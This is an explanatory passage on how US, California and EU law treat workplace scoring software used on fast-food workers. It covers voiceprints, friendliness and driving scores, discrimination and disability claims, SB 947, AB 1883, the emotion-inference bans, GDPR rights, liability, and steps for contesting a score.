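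A voiceprint is a measurement that can identify a speaker, not just a recording of speech. Software doesn't need one to count how often a worker says "thank you", but it probably does if it credits sales to the right cashier by comparing voices with stored samples. That software may also measure the customer's voice. In 2022, a federal judge allowed an Illinois drive-through customer to pursue a claim that McDonald's automated ordering system had collected the customer's voiceprint.

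### Discrimination and disability

An employer that marks workers down because of an accent or a disability may be discriminating even if nobody intended to. Federal law on race and national origin discrimination covers employers with at least 15 employees. It prohibits even a neutral measure if it disadvantages one group, unless the measure is job-related and necessary for the business. A friendliness score that misses more phrases from Spanish-speaking workers is a plausible example. A worker challenging such a score would need figures for the whole group, because one person's low score proves very little.

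Federal enforcement of this rule has almost stopped. After a presidential order in 2025, the Equal Employment Opportunity Commission (EEOC) decided to close its pending cases of unintentional discrimination. Congress hasn't changed the statute, so workers can still sue, but they will have to find and pay for their own experts.

Disability law is more useful to an individual worker. The Americans with Disabilities Act, which also covers employers with at least 15 employees, requires reasonable accommodation unless that would cause undue hardship. A worker who stammers could ask the restaurant to leave their orders out of the phrase count, and a driver with a bad knee could ask it not to rank their time on foot. Employers don't have to accept a lower standard of work. If an employer objects on that ground, the worker's best answer is that the job requires polite service, and the software's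 count is only one way of estimating it.

California's discrimination rules have explicitly covered automated decision systems since October 2025. Fox Rothschild's *Employment Discrimination Using AI Is Still Discrimination* (2025) quotes a warning in the rules that analysing tone of voice may discriminate by race, national origin, gender or disability. The example concerns job applicants, but the ban on unjustified adverse effects covers employment opportunities more broadly. Employers must also keep automated-decision data for at least four years, according to the California Civil Rights Department's *Civil Rights Council Secures Approval for Regulations to Protect Against Employment Discrimination* (2025). A restaurant that deletes its phrase counts each week could therefore break the rules even if its scoring does not discriminate.

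### Organising, and paying for the phone

The National Labor Relations Act protects most private-sector employees who act together over working conditions, whether or not they have a union. Two drivers who compare their scores and ask the manager to change the threshold are protected, but a driver who complains only about their own score may not be. The Act does not cover supervisors, and it is unclear whether driver captains like Corrin Kearney are supervisors. A captain who decides whom to discipline may count as one, but a captain who must write up everyone scoring below 85 exercises very little judgement and so may not.

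If workers have a union, their employer normally has to bargain over new monitoring that could lead to discipline, and give the union the information it needs to represent them. The union could ask for every warning based on a score in the past year, with the trip data. It could also bargain for a minimum number of trips, access to clips or a ban on using scores in discipline. But few American fast-food workers have a union, and in February 2025 the labour board's acting general counsel withdrew a memo that had proposed stricter limits on surveillance. The Inland Empire Labor and Community Center lists bargaining rights over surveillance tools and shared governance among the policies that states are now considering.

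Federal law doesn't generally make employers pay for a phone app they require, but it forbids work expenses that push pay below the minimum wage. A driver who works 25 hours a week at $8 an hour earns $200, not counting tips. The federal minimum for those hours is $181.25, so the store breaks the law if the driver's unreimbursed costs for the week exceed $18.75. A data plan alone is unlikely to cost that much, but petrol and wear on the car also count. California and Illinois require employers to reimburse necessary work expenses regardless of the wage. In California that includes a reasonable share of the phone bill, even if the driver has an unlimited plan and the app adds nothing to the bill.

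### What California passed in 2026

California's governor, Gavin Newsom, vetoed the first "No Robo Bosses" bill, SB 7, in October 2025. He objected to its "unfocused notification requirements" and its restrictions on using customer ratings, according to *SB 947 (McNerney)* (Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, 2026). Senator Jerry McNerney then introduced a narrower bill, SB 947, which passed the Assembly 53 to 14 and the Senate 28 to 10, according to his office. Newsom signed it on 30 September 2026. No other state bans employers from relying solely on automated systems to discipline and dismiss workers, according to *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026).

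On the same day, he signed AB 1883, which bans AI surveillance tools that infer employees' emotions. The state privacy agency's separate rules on automated decisions take effect in January.

| | SB 947 | AB 1883 | Privacy agency's rules |
|---|---|---|---|
| Binding from | 1 July 2027 | 1 January 2027 | 1 January 2027 |
| Main subject | Discipline and dismissal | Inferring emotions and collecting neural data | Significant decisions that technology makes with little or no human involvement |
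| What it requires | A human check, a notice and a description of the worker's data | No such tools | Notice, access and, with exceptions, a way to opt out |
| Who enforces it | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors | Labor Commissioner and public prosecutors | Privacy agency and attorney general |

SB 947 covers any score that is derived from machine learning, statistical modelling, data analytics or AI and helps to make decisions that materially affect people. The enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), excludes calculators and databases. DriveScore probably counts as data analytics even if it is only a points rule, so its vendor probably couldn't avoid the law by saying that the score doesn't use AI.

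An employer may not rely *solely* on such a system to discipline or dismiss an employee. If it relies *primarily* on one, a human has to corroborate the decision. The employer also has to give the worker a separate written notice in plain language that names a person to contact, and describe the worker's own data on request. The law doesn't define "primarily".

If Kearney's store rule were used in California, a captain who copied 83 onto a warning form, with no power to do otherwise, would add nothing to the score, and the store would arguably be relying on it alone. The store would have a better defence if the captain opened the trip record and confirmed three hard stops, because the law allows corroboration with the same data that produced the score. That check is weak, because the record still won't show why the driver braked. But an employer may not use the output if the reviewer concludes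 that it is "inaccurate, incomplete, or misleading", and a score that omits the reason for an emergency stop may well be "incomplete".

The June version of the bill was stronger than the final law. It required an independent investigation, gave workers a copy of 12 months of data, and made the employer name the vendor and the product. It also covered independent contractors and "deactivation", which is close to a lockout. The final law mentions deactivation only in a passage on evidence, apparently left over from the earlier version. A store could therefore argue that a lockout pending retraining isn't discipline. That argument looks weak if the driver loses three shifts' pay, but nobody has tested it. Successive summaries in CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) show that legislators also removed workers' own right to sue.

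The law still makes it easier for workers to contest discipline. Once somebody shows that an automated system played a part in a disciplinary decision, the employer has to prove either that it didn't rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. Otherwise, the worker would have to prove how the manager made the decision. The civil penalty is $500 per violation, so 40 improper warnings could cost a franchisee $20,000 if each counts as one violation, and a court action can add damages.

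SB 947 is hard to apply to a friendliness score for a whole shift. If a manager disciplines a worker over the score, the duty to corroborate applies, but the software may hold no data under that worker's name for the employer to describe. The human-check rule does not cover bonuses, coaching or the rota unless the employer uses them as discipline. A separate provision bars systems that prevent compliance with labour law. An hourly sales ranking might break that provision if it leads to workers losing their jobs for taking the rest breaks California requires.

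AB 1883 applies more directly to warmth scores. It forbids using AI surveillance tools on employees for "recognizing, or making inferences or predictions about, an individual's emotional state", according to the text reproduced in GovBuddy's *AB 1883* (2026). Software that rates whether a worker sounds irritated is almost certainly banned. Counting "please" and "thank you" probably isn't an inference about emotion, as long as the company doesn't present the count as evidence of how workers feel. The enacted text doesn't limit the ban to predictions from biometric data, although ABC News' *California Gov. Gavin Newsom signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) describes it that way. A program that reads a transcript and labels the worker "annoyed" could therefore be banned too.

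The law doesn't specify a starting date. *California Closes Legislative Session with Significant AI and Privacy Developments* explains that such laws generally take effect in California on the following 1 January. Workers can't sue directly under this law either, because amendments removed that right, according to the California Hospital Association's *Bill Tracker*.

### California's privacy rules

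The California Consumer Privacy Act covers employees as well as customers, but only at larger businesses, mainly those with annual revenue above about $26.6 million. It probably covers a franchisee with 36 restaurants, but usually not one with two. Workers at a covered business can already ask it for the specific personal information it has collected about them and ask it to correct errors. A driver, for example, can ask for braking records without waiting for a warning.

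Businesses must comply with California's new rules on automated decisions from 1 January 2027, according to the California Privacy Protection Agency's *California Finalizes Regulations to Strengthen Consumers' Privacy* (2025). The definition of a significant decision, quoted by PYMNTS, includes employment opportunities and compensation, so it may cover bonuses, which SB 947 leaves out. Whether a vendor calls its product AI doesn't matter, because the agency removed references to AI and explained that the rules cover any technology that processes personal information and replaces, or substantially replaces, human decisions.

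Consumer Watchdog's *CA Privacy Agency OKs Watered Down Algorithmic Regulations* objects that companies could escape the privacy rules by adding a human reviewer in name only. The rules partly prevent this by requiring the reviewer to understand the output, consider it with other relevant information and have authority to change the decision. Kearney's captaincy, as Kearney describes it, wouldn't qualify. If a manager genuinely looked into each case, the privacy rules wouldn't apply to the decision, but SB 947 still would if the score remained the main reason for the discipline. Meeting SB 947's notice duty doesn't excuse a business from the privacy rules.

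### Employers' objections

The California Restaurant Association opposed both bills. According to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection, the business coalition against SB 947 argued that the bill burdened firms of every size, covered low-risk tools and would expose small employers to costly lawsuits over any misstep. The coalition also feared the bill would discourage tools that can reduce bias.

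Lawsuits are much less of a worry now that workers can't sue under this law. Checking also takes little time if warnings are rare, since a manager can read one trip record in a few minutes. The point about small firms is stronger, because a franchisee with one restaurant may have no way to find out how the vendor calculated the score and yet has to defend it. The bias argument is reasonable but limited, because SB 947 doesn't stop a manager from using the score, only from relying on it alone.

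Businesses opposing AB 1883 pointed to tools that detect shouting, unsafe driving or inappropriate behaviour towards customers. The final text does not prohibit measuring how loud a voice is or detecting whether a driver is holding a phone, and it expressly allows surveillance tools that ensure safety. It is less clear how that allowance fits with the emotion ban. A camera that detects drowsiness is probably allowed, but one that reports "anger" at the wheel is open to dispute.

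### Elsewhere in the United States

A 2021 New York City law gives fast-food workers the strongest protection against dismissal, whether or not AI is involved. It covers chains with at least 30 restaurants nationally. After a probation period of up to 30 days, an employer can't dismiss a worker, suspend them indefinitely or cut their hours by more than 15% without just cause or a genuine economic reason. The employer normally has to use progressive discipline first and give written reasons. In a dispute, the employer has to show that the rule was reasonable, that it applied the rule consistently and that it investigated fairly, all of which would be hard to show for a single-trip threshold.

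Since January 2026, Illinois has required employers to tell employees when they use AI in decisions such as promotion, discipline and dismissal, and has barred AI that has a discriminatory effect. It doesn't require a human to make the decision. Colorado passed a wider law on high-risk AI in 2024 but postponed it to June 2026 under heavy pressure to rewrite it, so employers there need to check the current text. Texas, where Kearney works, has a newer AI law that prohibits intentional discrimination, but an unequal effect alone isn't enough to prove it. The Texas law doesn't give drivers the right to have a score explained.

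### Europe's ban on inferring emotions

Since February 2025, the EU's AI Act has banned AI systems that infer people's emotions in the workplace, except for medical or safety reasons. Fines can reach €35 million or 7% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher. In guidelines that don't bind the courts, the European Commission interprets the ban as covering inferences from biometric data, such as a face or the sound of a voice. Its examples of forbidden uses include a call centre tracking its employees' anger through their voices.

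Scoring a cashier's tone for warmth is therefore very likely illegal in the EU. Using the score for customer service rather than safety doesn't change that, and neither does the worker's consent. A vendor might defend the score as a prediction of customers' impressions, but a regulator would probably look at whether the product still labels workers as cheerful or irritated. The guidelines do allow such scoring for private training if the results never reach human resources and can't affect the worker's assessment.

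On this reading, the European ban doesn't cover counting polite phrases in a transcript, because text isn't biometric data. Measuring how loudly a worker speaks is also allowed, but concluding from the volume that the worker is angry is not. The European ban is narrower in this respect than California's, which may cover emotional judgements based on text alone.

Systems that the ban doesn't cover may still count as high-risk if an employer uses them to monitor and evaluate performance or to decide on promotion or dismissal. Employers will then have to assign competent people to oversee the system, keep logs, and tell workers and their representatives before using it. Workers will be able to ask for an explanation of decisions that significantly affect them. The Act originally set 2 August 2026 for these duties, but amendments agreed this year postpone them to 2 December 2027. DriveScore might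 be exempt from them entirely, because the Act doesn't cover software that only follows rules written by people. Whether the score is really AI therefore matters more in the EU than in California.

### Data protection and works councils

European workers can use the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) before 2027, and it covers scores whether or not they use AI. It gives people a right not to be subject to a decision based solely on automated processing if the decision has a legal or similarly significant effect, with exceptions for contracts, specific laws and explicit consent. When an employer relies on the contract or on consent, the worker can still demand human intervention, give their side and contest the result. Losing a job clearly counts as a significant effect, and a lockout that makes someone miss several shifts probably does too.

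An employer can't avoid this by having somebody click "approve". In 2023, the Amsterdam Court of Appeal ruled on Uber's dismissal of drivers for alleged fraud and found that human involvement in the process was little more than symbolic. Later that year, the EU's highest court held in a credit-scoring case that producing a score can itself be an automated decision if the recipient relies on it heavily. By that reasoning, a vendor whose driving score almost entirely determines who gets a warning may have its own legal duties.

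Workers also have a right to a copy of their data, normally within a month, and to a useful explanation of how any solely automated decision was made. The EU's Court of Justice ruled in 2025 that a formula alone isn't enough of an explanation and that trade secrets don't automatically justify withholding one. Britain is outside the AI Act and relaxed its limits on automated decisions in 2025, but it kept the rights to comment on a significant decision, get human intervention and contest the decision.

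Collective rights can matter more than individual ones. In Germany, a works council, the body that employees elect to represent them, has a say over technology that can monitor behaviour or performance. If a restaurant has a works council, the employer can't introduce a leaderboard on its own. Couriers who work through apps also have rights under the EU's directive on platform work, which member states had to put into national law by 2 December 2026. It requires a human to make any decision to suspend or close a courier's account. The directive usually doesn't cover drivers on a pizza store's payroll.

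### Who is liable

The franchisee is usually the employer, so it is the safest starting point for a claim. The chain may also be liable, depending on the law. Under the federal labour board's current test, a company is a joint employer only if it exercises substantial, direct and immediate control over essential working conditions. Supplying software to franchisees probably isn't enough to meet that test, but setting the threshold and locking out the drivers comes much closer.

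California's new laws use a broader definition. In the text reproduced by GovBuddy, an employer includes anyone who directly or indirectly "exercises control over the wages, hours, or working conditions" of a person. Domino's or Burger King could fit that description if it dictated how franchisees must use scores. The June draft of SB 947 also mentioned control over access to work, which would have applied more clearly to a chain-wide lockout. Those words were removed, which gives chains room to argue that imposing a lockout doesn't make them employers.

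A vendor is harder to hold liable. In California, it may be liable for discrimination if it acts as the employer's agent, because the state's highest court ruled in 2023 that such agents can be directly responsible. Selling a dashboard to a franchisee may not make the vendor an agent. Under the GDPR, responsibility depends on who decides why and how to use the data. If the chain and the franchisee decide together, a worker can exercise their data rights against either. Workers rarely know who decided what, so it makes sense to send the same request to the chain, the franchisee and the vendor, and to keep the replies.

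### How to contest a score

1. **Record the event the same day.** The note needs the time, the place, the order number, what happened and who saw it, with a picture of the score if store rules allow one. "7.42 p.m., Oak Street, braked from 30 mph because a car reversed out" is better than a page about unfairness written two weeks later. Nobody needs the employer's permission to keep such a note. Secretly recording the conversation with the manager is another matter, and in California it may be a crime.

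2. **Ask in writing for the data and the rule.** The data are the reading, time and location of each event, or the phrase count and any clip. The rule is the limit, the points lost, the period averaged, the threshold and the consequence. European workers have a legal right to their data, and so do workers at larger Californian businesses. From July 2027, other Californian employees will have a right to a description of the data once an employer has disciplined them mainly on the basis of a score. That doesn't include the formula. A union can often demand it anywhere in the United States. A driver without one in Texas depends on the store's goodwill, though asking costs nothing, and a refusal may be useful later.

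3. **Show what the number leaves out.** If one bad trip pulled the average below the threshold, the driver should say so and explain what happened on it. For a friendliness score, a tally of missed phrases will persuade a manager more readily than general research on accents. In Europe, workers have a right to put their side of a solely automated decision. SB 947 will make the context matter in California, because a reviewer who finds the score misleading can't let the employer use it. Elsewhere, a manager may listen or not, unless a contract or a law like New York City's requires a fair investigation.

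4. **Ask for a named person to decide.** That person should be able to cancel the warning or restore access, and should write down the reasons. European data protection law gives a right to this for solely automated decisions, and California's law will require human corroboration for discipline that rests mainly on a score. Most American workers can only ask. It is worth asking for pay during a lockout in the same message, and for the removal of the disputed event, not just a promise to ignore it.

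5. **Request an accommodation if a disability affects the score.** The worker should name the limitation, explain how it changes the measurement and propose a remedy, such as leaving them out of a ranking. The employer may ask for medical evidence. This is a legal right at American employers with 15 or more employees, and in California at those with five or more. It applies before any warning, so there is no reason to wait for one. An accent isn't a disability, and a worker whose accent causes the errors should complain of national-origin or race discrimination instead.

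6. **Take it to colleagues, a union or a regulator.** Asking together with a co-worker strengthens the case and usually brings the protection of federal labour law. The deadlines for outside complaints are short. The labour board allows six months, and the EEOC 180 days, or 300 where a state agency enforces a similar law. California's Civil Rights Department generally allows three years. Its Labor Commissioner will handle complaints about SB 947, under which an employer may not punish anyone for making one. In the EU, the national data protection authority takes complaints free of charge. An internal appeal doesn't normally stop any of these clocks, so a worker whose manager has promised to "look into it" should file before the date passes.
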